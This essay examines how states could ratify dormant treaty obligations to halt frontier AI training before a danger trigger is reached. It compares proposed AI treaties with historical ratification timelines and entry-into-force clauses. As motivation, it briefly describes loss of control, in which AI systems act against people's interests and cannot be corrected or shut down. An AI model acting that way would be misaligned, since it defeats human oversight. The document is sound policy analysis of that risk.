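# Ratifying dormant AI treaty obligations before any trigger is reached

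## What a dormant halt obligation is and the steps it must pass through

Some proposals would have states agree now to stop training the most powerful AI systems later if a stated danger comes close. Such an agreement creates a dormant obligation, a duty that states have already accepted but that requires nothing of them until a stated event occurs. The event, or the official finding that it has occurred, is the trigger. Mutual-defence pacts work the same way. Allies accept the duty to defend one another during peacetime, but it requires nothing of them until an attack occurs.

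In the AI proposals, the duty is a training halt, a legally required stop to AI training runs above a stated size or capability. A training run is the computation that sets a model's internal parameters, and developers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The halt is meant to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. A halt after control is lost would come too late, so the trigger has to be an earlier event, such as a finding that a model has come too close to that point.

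The design appeals partly because treaties are slow and the evidence of danger may leave little warning time (the time between the first evidence that would justify a halt and the point after which a halt no longer helps). States that finish the legal work early have less to do when the evidence arrives. Governments that doubt the danger can also accept a dormant obligation more easily than an immediate halt, because they expect never to have to carry it out, while an immediate halt requires sacrifices from companies and governments now. But a promise that has required no sacrifice so far gives other states little reason to believe it will be kept once keeping it becomes difficult.

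### The chain from treaty text to shutdown

Eight steps lie between a negotiated text and an idle data centre. The table gives them in their usual order.

| Step | What happens | Can states complete it before the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adoption | The negotiating states settle the final wording. | Yes |
| 2. Signature | A state's representative signs. For most large treaties this signals an intention to join and does not yet bind the state to the treaty's main duties. | Yes |
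| 3. Ratification | The state formally consents to be bound, usually after domestic approval. | Yes |
| 4. Entry into force | The treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it, often once a minimum number have done so. | Yes |
| 5. Implementing legislation | Each state passes a domestic law that gives the treaty duty effect on companies and people. | Yes |
| 6. Trigger finding | The responsible body finds that the stated event has occurred. | No, but they can settle who decides, on what evidence and by what vote. |
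| 7. Order to developers | A national authority tells particular developers to stop particular runs. | No, but they can name the authority and draft the order. |
| 8. Physical stop | Operators end the runs, and somebody confirms it. | No, but they can put monitoring in place. |

The order of the first five steps varies somewhat. Some states pass the domestic law before they ratify, so that they never owe a duty they cannot perform. A state may also skip the fifth step if a treaty provision is self-executing, meaning that courts and officials can apply it without a further statute. A halt clause is poorly suited to this because it would normally require governments to make sure that training stops, and a company's lawyers could fairly argue that it imposes no duty on the company itself.

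A dormant obligation shortens the activation delay, the time from the event that should set off the trigger to the moment training stops. It removes steps one to five from that delay and leaves the last three. But any of the first five left unfinished adds its whole duration back. If a treaty needs twenty ratifications and has nineteen when the danger appears, no state has a duty to halt. If the treaty is in force but one member never passed its domestic law, that state owes the others a halt that its officials have no power to order.

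### The conditional AI safety treaty

A conditional AI safety treaty requires a training halt only once its trigger is met. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, proposed the idea under that name in late 2024. Countries including the United States and China would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The proposal built on "if-then commitments", which take effect if developers or testers find that a model has crossed a capability red line. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended such commitments in the journal *Science* earlier that year.

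Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed existing treaty proposals and proposed their own. Their treaty would cover models above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP. Developers of these models would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. They would also examine models during development, with access to their inner workings. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that its development paused.

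So most of this treaty would bind from the first day, including audits and reporting duties for cloud providers, and only the pause would wait for a finding. The pause is also narrower than in the 2024 version, where a single judgement that AI had come too close would stop all potentially unsafe training in every member state. In the 2025 version, the institutes judge a particular model, and a finding would stop work on that model only. A rival company could carry on until the institutes reached the same conclusion about its system, so the sixth, seventh and eighth steps would have to be repeated for each developer.

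Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty's halt to apply to private and public developers and, ideally, to military as well as civilian models. They also oppose the exemption that several other proposals would allow for an international research institute.

They hold that the treaty could work only with the United States and China as parties, because a state that halts alone gives its rivals time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI. It roughly estimates that a lone American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer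 did. Trump has put the American lead at a year or more, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A larger lead would make a lone pause safer, but he offered it as a reason not to slow down.

Chinese membership also raises the question of whose finding would trigger a halt. Scholefield and colleagues noted that China had no official national institute at the time of their review, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. Institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. In that case, China and the United States would each base a halt on their own findings unless they accepted each other's results. Scholefield and colleagues think such mutual recognition would likely be necessary, but they do not give a voting rule for the institutes or explain what happens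 if one finds a danger and another does not.

A harder gap is that the proposal sets two different standards of proof. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but then says the pause follows if they determine that it does. A model can easily fall between the two, when nobody can show that it is safe or that it is dangerous. The United Kingdom's institute had already acknowledged, as the review records, that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. If doubt counts against the developer, then on that account no frontier model could pass, and the halt would take effect almost from the start. If it counts in the developer's favour, the trigger may never be met. Luca Righetti, whose argument the review also covers, wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers and the public, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could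 build a biological weapon with a model's help. An equivalent trial for loss of control is much harder to picture, since a convincing demonstration might itself be the event the treaty is meant to prevent.

The proposal gives little detail on treaty law. Scholefield and colleagues make the states responsible for enforcement, including any pause, but their recommendations contain no conditions for entry into force, no provision for applying the treaty provisionally before then, and no model for the domestic law that an order to a company would need. The proposal assumes steps two to five of the chain, which a dormant obligation is supposed to complete in advance.

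A more basic objection, raised by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick among others, is that states are unlikely to conclude such agreements soon, given geopolitical and economic competition, the different approaches of Washington, Beijing and Brussels, and the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying. These critics would rather strengthen the existing patchwork of institutions and non-binding commitments. The slowness of ratification is partly a reason to start early, because a process that takes years should not begin in an emergency. Competition is the more serious problem. Deferring the burden of a halt may get more signatures, but it does not make the United States and China less interested in beating each other.

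### A halt without a trigger

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, takes the opposite course. It is meant to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until somebody knows how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. The United States and China would govern it through an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and other countries would join over time.

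The ban would restrict training as soon as the agreement bound its parties, because developers had already passed the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 about thirty models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times the limit. A FLOP limit can be dormant if states set it above any training run developers have yet attempted. Such a trigger requires an honest count of operations but no expert judgement of danger. But it is a cruder measure, since two runs of equal size can produce models of quite different ability.

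Scher and colleagues would not wait, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities, and a plan to stop just short of them may overshoot. A halt also has to come before a dangerous model exists. Once somebody has trained one, governments must control its everyday use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive supervision. During a delay, chips spread and states may build secret facilities. Training methods also improve, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a FLOP limit left unchanged in a dormant treaty for three years would allow models as capable as those that needed 27 times as much computation when states agreed the limit.

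The point about prediction is the strongest of these, and it applies most strongly to a trigger that depends on expert evaluation, like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose. The worry about hidden chips is easier to answer. Their treaty would have states monitor chip transfers and data centres from the outset, though it would not gather the chips into supervised sites as MIRI's proposal would.

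MIRI's plan has its own timing problem. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and MIRI lists an alarming crisis or near miss among the events that could create it. If such an event did so, the warning would come before step one. Governments would have a draft, but they would still have to adopt, sign, ratify and bring it into force while the danger grew. Under a conditional treaty, the same warning would come after step five, if all had gone well. MIRI's staged plan would do some preparation beforehand, by tracking chips and testing ways to verify limits, but it would leave the binding commitment until later.

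MIRI's draft also doesn't settle how it would become binding. Article XIV dates the first review conference from entry into force, but none of the fifteen articles sets the conditions for entry into force. The draft goes further than Scholefield and colleagues on domestic law, because under Article IX each party would enact or amend whatever statutes it needed to penalise prohibited research.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

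No binding treaty limits frontier training. The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. MIRI's staged plan puts secure channels of this sort in its second stage and negotiations over training limits in its third. It was unclear what would count as an incident, a question an investor raised in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The drafters of any trigger would face a harder version of that question. The two presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in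 Shenzhen, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to a transcript in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely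 for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

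## How long ratification takes, in ordinary years and in a crisis

Ratifying a signed treaty and bringing it into force can take years, so backers of a conditional AI safety treaty need to know how long these steps usually take and how much a frightening event speeds them up.

### Ordinary years

Bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, are a good starting point because there are thousands of them and each needs only two ratifications. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson 2013) examines why governments ratify some quickly and leave others unratified for years, using 2,595 treaties from the first in 1959 up to 2007. The results generally supported the paper's predictions that delays would be longer where a country's institutions constrain its executive and where a government struggles to foresee domestic obstacles when it signs.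 They also generally supported its prediction that the relationship between the two countries would matter.

Haftel and Thompson report in *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification* that governments signed investment treaties at a faster rate after the Cold War but took longer on average to ratify them. About 600 were still unratified when they wrote, including some signed by large economies such as Brazil and Russia. Like those treaties, a training halt agreed between the United States and China would need only two ratifications, and these figures suggest that needing so few does not guarantee speed.

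A treaty's content also affects whether states ratify it. Spilker and Koubi, in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, studied whether 162 countries ratified 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000. They classed a treaty as "hard" if it had precise obligations, strong monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. States were less likely to ratify hard treaties, and more likely to ratify those that offered technical assistance. Other political scientists have found that escape clauses attract members.

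A training halt belongs at the hard end of that scale because it would need a precise limit and inspectors to check compliance. Making the halt dormant softens it, since a duty that may never take effect works a little like an escape clause. But the audits and reporting in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would not be dormant, and provisions of that kind put states off.

None of these samples includes anything close to a training halt. Investment treaties seldom affect a country's military standing, and the data omit every attempt that failed before a treaty was concluded. The samples are a better guide to how ordinary governments behave than to how the United States and China would handle a halt.

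Two recent treaties give a sense of the ordinary pace.

| Treaty | Adopted | Ratifications needed | In force | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 8 July 2005 | Two-thirds of the parties to the original convention (102 by the end) | 8 May 2016 | 10 years 10 months |
| High Seas Treaty | 19 June 2023 | 60 | 17 January 2026 | 2 years 7 months |

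The nuclear amendment extended an older convention, which mainly protected nuclear material in international transport, to material that countries use, store or move at home. Hardly any government objected to this aim, but the amendment still took almost eleven years to enter into force. Two-thirds of the original convention's members had to ratify it, so the number of ratifications needed rose as more countries joined the convention. The United States was among the countries that ratified late. Its Senate approved the amendment in September 2008, but Congress did not pass the accompanying criminal law until June 2015, and the government deposited its ratification that July. The lack of implementing legislation (step five) had held up step three.

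The High Seas Treaty, which allows states to create protected areas in waters outside any country's control, took two and a half years to enter into force, including a 120-day waiting period that the negotiators wrote into the text. That would be slow in an emergency, but it may be close to the best that a large UN treaty can do without a crisis. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which also needed 60 ratifications, took almost twelve years from its signing in 1982.

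### After a shock

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That summer, government experts spent about four weeks in Vienna drafting a treaty on reporting such accidents. The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Early Notification Convention on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, 184 days after the explosion.

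The convention needed the consent of only three states, which could give it by signature alone, and it entered into force 30 days after the third consented. The 31 days between adoption and entry into force were therefore about the shortest possible. No single country could hold it up, because no particular country's consent was required. The Soviet Union joined in December 1986 and the United States, which had the most reactors, in September 1988, so the convention was in force for nearly two years without binding the United States.

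The nuclear accident notification treaty placed few demands on its parties. They must promptly report any accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border and supply technical details, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The IAEA's members adopted a companion treaty on emergency assistance on the same day. It also needed three states to join before it took effect, which happened on 26 February 1987, four months after the notification treaty. Assistance raises harder questions, such as who pays and what legal immunity foreign rescue teams have, which may explain the delay.

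The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is closer to a training halt, because it restrained the leading states in an arms race. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom opened the final talks in Moscow on 15 July, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the treaty on 5 August. It needed only those three states' ratifications and entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after signature.

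Most of those 66 days went to the US Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had made their support conditional on an energetic programme of underground testing and on keeping the ability to resume atmospheric tests. They could ask for underground testing because the treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963.

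That exemption also removed the dispute that had blocked agreement. The three governments had been negotiating since 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Each side could already detect tests in the atmosphere with its own instruments. The 66 days followed nearly five years of talks, and the parties reached agreement by dropping the ban on underground tests, which was the hardest part to verify. A ban on all nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, has still not entered into force.

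The Paris Agreement on climate change had a much higher threshold for entry into force, requiring at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015 and opened it for signature on 22 April 2016. China and the United States, with about 38 per cent of emissions between them by the UN's count, joined on 3 September. The European Union joined on 5 October, which took the total over the threshold, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, just under eleven months after adoption.

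Each country chooses its own emissions target under the Paris Agreement and has no legal duty to meet it. Near the end of the talks, negotiators changed "shall" to "should" in the clause on rich countries' cuts so that President Obama could accept the agreement without asking the Senate. EU ministers agreed to ratify without waiting for every member state to finish its own procedure. Nobody with enough influence to stop the agreement tried to.

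Obama's government and its allies had a political reason to hurry, because Donald Trump had promised to leave the Paris Agreement if elected on 8 November 2016. No party could give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force, and the notice then took a year to take effect. By joining before the election, they kept the United States in until 4 November 2020. The country rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. When a president joins an agreement without the Senate, a successor can leave the same way, which is a serious weakness in a duty that might have to lie dormant for a decade.

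Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, the Western military alliance, on 18 May 2022, twelve weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The allies signed the accession protocols on 5 July. All 30 had to ratify them, and by the end of September all but Turkey and Hungary had done so for both countries. Finland became a member on 4 April 2023, 273 days after the protocols were signed, and Sweden on 7 March 2024, 611 days after the signing.

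Turkey accused Sweden of sheltering Kurdish militants and tied its approval of Sweden's NATO membership to the purchase of American F-16 fighter jets. The Turkish parliament approved it on 23 January 2024, and Washington cleared the sale three days later. Hungary complained about Swedish criticism of its democracy and voted on 26 February, three days after it had agreed to buy Swedish fighter jets. Montenegro and North Macedonia, which joined in 2017 and 2020 without a comparable emergency, had each needed twelve to fourteen months. The war in Ukraine therefore shortened Finland's wait by a few months, but Sweden waited longer than either of the peacetime entrants.

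### Whether a training halt could move as fast

The speed of ratification depends on how many countries have a veto and how much each of them wants something in return, rather than on how many must ratify. The Chernobyl convention and the test ban each needed only three states and took between one and just over two months. But the Paris Agreement needed 55 and still took less time than Sweden's accession to NATO, which needed 30. Any sufficiently large group of emitters could bring Paris into force, so a reluctant government could only stay outside, whereas a reluctant NATO member could block Sweden's accession for everybody.

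By that measure, a halt treaty looks manageable. If Scholefield and colleagues are right that it could work only with the United States and China as members, two countries hold a veto, one fewer than in 1963, however many ratifications the text requires. But both would know they were indispensable. Turkey used its position to get fighter jets, and Beijing could likewise make its ratification depend on relief from American restrictions on advanced chips.

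A better explanation for the speed of the fast treaties is that none of them made a powerful state give up something it badly wanted to keep. The test ban comes nearest, but weapons programmes continued underground. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-lasting contamination and that old ones be upgraded towards the same standard. The United States was among the opponents, and in February 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. The shock was of the same kind as Chernobyl, but the Swiss proposal would have cost money.

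An immediate training halt would resemble the Swiss amendment far more than the Chernobyl convention, which is the best argument for a dormant halt. NATO's enlargement supports the idea that states accept a duty more easily when they expect never to carry it out. Within three months, 28 allies approved membership for Finland and Sweden, even though a promise to fight for another country is about as heavy a commitment as a state can make.

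It is uncertain how far the Finnish case applies to an AI treaty. Allies believed that promising to defend Finland would make an attack on it less likely, so ratifying lowered the chance that they would have to keep the promise. A promise to halt training would not make the trigger less likely to be met, because models would go on improving whether or not the treaty existed. If the treaty's supporters are right about the danger, the trigger would quite probably be met. A senator who took the treaty seriously would therefore have to vote as though the halt were coming.

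A halt treaty would also be harder to verify than the 1963 test ban, which governments could check from outside each other's territory. A test ban that relied on inspections would probably have met the resistance that had blocked agreement since 1958. No instrument detects a training run from abroad the way air samples reveal an atmospheric explosion. That pushes a halt treaty towards data centre inspections, and so towards the hard provisions that Spilker and Koubi found deter ratification.

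All the fast treaties also had long preparation behind them. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, a year before Chernobyl, and the drafters could build on them. The test ban followed years of talks, Paris followed two decades of climate conferences, and NATO uses much the same short protocol for every new member. A crisis seems able to make governments move faster on a text they already have. It is much less clear that a crisis can help them write one, and the only texts for a training halt are proposals by nonprofits and researchers.

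### The AI treaty that already exists

The only AI treaty to reach the ratification stage is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention shows how quickly governments ratify an AI treaty when nothing forces them to, though it does not cover halting training.

The Council's foreign ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 (Agence Europe, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*). It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, and ten signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Council's then secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped ratifications would quickly follow, Eunews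 reported. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). China has not signed.

Only two of the 21 have ratified. The European Union did so on 15 May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the monthly log of the Council of Europe's treaty office. As of 26 November, that month's log listed nothing new on the convention. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed but not ratified.

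The convention needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month wait, according to Eunews. The European Union and Bosnia have ratified it, but only Bosnia counts towards the three because the EU is not a Council member. Three more signatories must ratify, including at least two members. Even if they all did so immediately, the convention could not bind anyone before March 2027, almost three years after its adoption.

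The convention doesn't require much either, since each party decides how to deal with risks from private companies, provided that its approach is consistent with the convention's purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, and Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures". The European Union has declared that it will meet this duty through its AI Act, which had become law before it signed, but it still took 20 months to ratify after signing. The European Parliament consented only on 11 March 2026 (CADE, *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention*, 2026), by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Bosnia ratified less than eleven months after signing.

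So a treaty can be undemanding, need few ratifications, have majority support and still take years to enter into force. The Chernobyl convention was about as undemanding and needed two fewer ratifications, and it was in force a month after adoption. Part of the difference is that states could join it by signature alone, but the larger part is probably that governments had just watched a reactor burn. Nobody has had a reason to hurry the AI convention, and a dormant halt treaty would have the same problem if states opened it for signature in a year without a crisis.

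The other long-running AI negotiation, on autonomous weapons, is less advanced. States agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to spend two more years on a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

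## Entry-into-force clauses and where the trigger sits

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, a number its drafters chose. Drafters of a halt treaty would also have to choose a number, and they would have to decide what the trigger activates, which is a less familiar choice. It could activate a single duty in a treaty that already binds its members, or it could bring the whole treaty into force.

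### The default rule and the usual conditions

Article 24 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets the negotiating states decide how and when their treaty enters into force. If they don't decide, it enters into force only when all of them have consented to be bound. A state that consents later is bound from the date of its consent, unless the treaty sets another date. The final clauses, such as those on how states ratify, apply as soon as the states adopt the text, because states must follow them to bring the treaty into force. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. The convention itself needed 35 ratifications to enter into force, which took from May 1969 to January 1980.

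By default, a treaty enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so drafters nearly always replace this rule. The simplest replacement is a required number of ratifications, such as the High Seas Treaty's 60, which can come from any states. Drafters can also list particular states that must ratify, or require ratifying states to account for a share of some total. Most treaties then add a waiting period so that governments can prepare.

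When a treaty's entry into force depends on a share of some total, one country's ratification can become essential, as if the treaty had named that country, even if nobody intended this. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the emissions of industrialised countries, needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, which had 36 per cent, pulled out in 2001, the other countries could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which had 17 per cent. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification of the protocol. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

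A halt treaty would most obviously set its ratification threshold as a share of the world's AI chips. American companies own most of them, so almost any large threshold would make US ratification necessary. Making China's ratification necessary would be much harder, because the threshold would have to exceed the share owned by the rest of the world combined. Drafters who need China would do better to name it among the states that must ratify.

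### A live treaty or a dormant one

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states tie entry into force to any event they choose, so a trigger can activate the whole treaty or only the halt duty. In a live treaty, states bring the text into force in the ordinary way and only the halt duty is dormant. Audits, declarations and inspections start at once, as they would under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal. In a dormant treaty, states ratify in advance, but the text does not bind them until the trigger is reached.

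A dormant treaty is easier to join because it needs no inspectors or budget and obliges no government to disclose anything about its data centres. Spilker and Koubi found that strong monitoring deters states, so more governments would probably ratify a dormant treaty.

The savings from keeping a treaty dormant lead to delay once the trigger is met. Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days from entry into force to hand over a register of its large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. States would then update the register at least every 90 days. If the treaty were already in force, inspectors would have a recent register on the day of the trigger. Under a dormant treaty, a 60-day waiting period would follow the trigger before the 120 days began, for a total of six months.

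It is also unclear who would decide that the trigger had been met, because a technical body created by the treaty would not exist until the treaty was in force. Drafters could rely on an existing body, such as the AI Safety Institutes. They could also choose a measurable trigger, such as a training run above a stated number of FLOP, but companies would not have to report their runs under a treaty that was not yet in force.

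States can also leave a dormant treaty more easily. Scher and colleagues would require a state to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal and, during that time, to remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable. A state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force can simply withdraw its ratification, as Russia did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. This is a serious flaw, because a government is most likely to want to leave when it sees the trigger approaching.

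### The test ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and 71 states signed that day, but thirty years later it is still not in force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will enter into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and the United Kingdom wanted to require ratification by India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to making its ratification a condition and blocked agreement in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted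 it over India's opposition.

Eight of the 44 have never ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000, but Putin revoked the ratification in November 2023, and Moscow gave the American failure to ratify as its reason, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank. A declaration on the Japanese foreign ministry's website puts the current count at 35 of the 44. In all, 178 states have ratified, but the more than 140 ratifications from outside the list do not count toward entry into force.

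The treaty cannot enter into force if a listed state refuses to ratify it. If entry into force is delayed, the states that have ratified can call conferences on how to speed it up, but these act by consensus and cannot shorten the list. The fourteenth conference met in New York on 26 September 2025. Bjertén (2025) reports in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* that delegates there spoke of new challenges since 2023 that put entry into force in jeopardy.

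The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, required every state in the region to ratify before it took force, but each state could waive that condition for itself. By April 1969, eleven had ratified and waived, enough to set up the treaty's agency. Cuba was the last to ratify, in 2002. A waiver suits a regional ban because members gain something even if a neighbour stays out. It would do less for a training halt, where the main fear is being the only one to stop.

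The test ban's signatories set up a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996 without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and its secretariat opened in Vienna the following March, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The commission runs the monitoring stations that the treaty will rely on, but no state can demand an inspection on another's territory until the treaty is in force. A dormant halt treaty could have a similar body to track chips and train inspectors before the trigger. The body would depend on continued funding for a treaty that might never take effect, and in late 2025 the test ban's signatories froze the commission's budget in cash terms for two years.

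Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Robert Floyd, executive secretary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization's preparatory commission, credits the treaty and its monitoring with helping to create a global norm against testing. He may be partly right, but Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all stopped testing before the treaty existed. Governments that already saw little need to test could easily go along with a treaty that was not in force. AI developers, by contrast, need another training run for each new model.

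### The arithmetic of required states

If each required state independently has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying within a year, the chance that all k states ratify in that time is 0.8^k. This is 64 per cent for two states, 11 per cent for ten and about 0.005 per cent for 44. The table also covers later years, assuming that each state that has not yet ratified has an 80 per cent chance of doing so each year.

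| Required states | All ratify within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 11% | 66% | 92% |
| 44 | 0.005% | 17% | 70% |

The model gives the 44-state treaty a 93 per cent chance of entering into force by the fourth year, but the real treaty is still nine states short after thirty years. The model's main error is to treat a state's reluctance as bad luck that may pass the following year. North Korea's chance of ratifying is probably close to zero every year, and the chance that all 44 ratify can never be higher than that of the least willing state, so one firm refusal matters more than the number of states on the list.

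A state's decision to ratify can also depend on what other states do. An article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the view that China would probably ratify the test ban if the United States did. Such links usually make the chance of full ratification higher than the product of the states' separate chances. If two states each have an 80 per cent chance, the chance that both ratify is between 60 per cent, if they never fail in the same year, and 80 per cent, if they always fail together. But links between states can also undo progress, as they did when Russia withdrew its ratification.

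A treaty is less likely to enter into force if it needs ratification by every state on a list than if it needs a set number of ratifications. If the test ban had needed any 35 of the 44, the same arithmetic would give a 62 per cent chance in the first year, and the treaty would now be in force, but without the United States, Russia, China or India. The negotiators wrote the list to avoid that outcome, and the treaty is still not in force.

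### A treaty that arrived on its last day

A trigger that only counts states can also fail if those states have nothing at stake. The Kyoto Protocol's first emission limits covered 2008 to 2012. On 8 December 2012, the parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which set new limits for 2013 to 2020. It needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties, or 144 of 192, followed by a 90-day wait. The 144th acceptance arrived on 2 October 2020, so the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

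Most of the governments whose acceptance counted were in developing countries with no limits under the amendment, so they had little reason to hurry. The countries that did have limits could not bring it into force by themselves. No state had a veto, and there was no major campaign against the amendment.

The delay did less damage than it might have, because the European Union and others cut emissions under their own laws in the meantime. Countries can also add up eight years of emissions afterwards and check the total against a target. A late training halt could not make up for lost time this way, because the models would already exist. An entry condition for a halt should therefore count only states that would have something to stop, such as those that host frontier developers or very large data centres.

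### What the AI drafts provide

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) includes a full set of final clauses. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Each later member would join on the 30th day after ratifying, and a state could leave with six months' notice.

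Entry into force under Miotti's clause would be very quick. Fiji ratified the test ban sixteen days after it opened, and under this clause Fiji and one other willing state could have brought a treaty into force that autumn, though it would have bound only those two. Some useful parts could still start early, including a hotline between leaders and regular tests of national plans to detect and stop a dangerous run. But the United States would be bound by the treaty's ban 30 days after ratifying, even if China had not ratified, and China would be in the same position if it ratified first, so each would have a good reason to wait for the other.

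Scher and colleagues' draft has no entry-into-force clause, so if governments adopted it unchanged, Article 24's default would require the consent of every state that had helped to draw up and adopt the text. If the United States and China negotiated alone, only those two would have to consent. If thirty governments negotiated, all thirty would have to, and if each had an independent 80 per cent chance of consenting within a year, the chance that all of them would do so is about 0.1 per cent. Negotiators would surely add a clause, but leaving it out would do more harm if many governments joined the talks.

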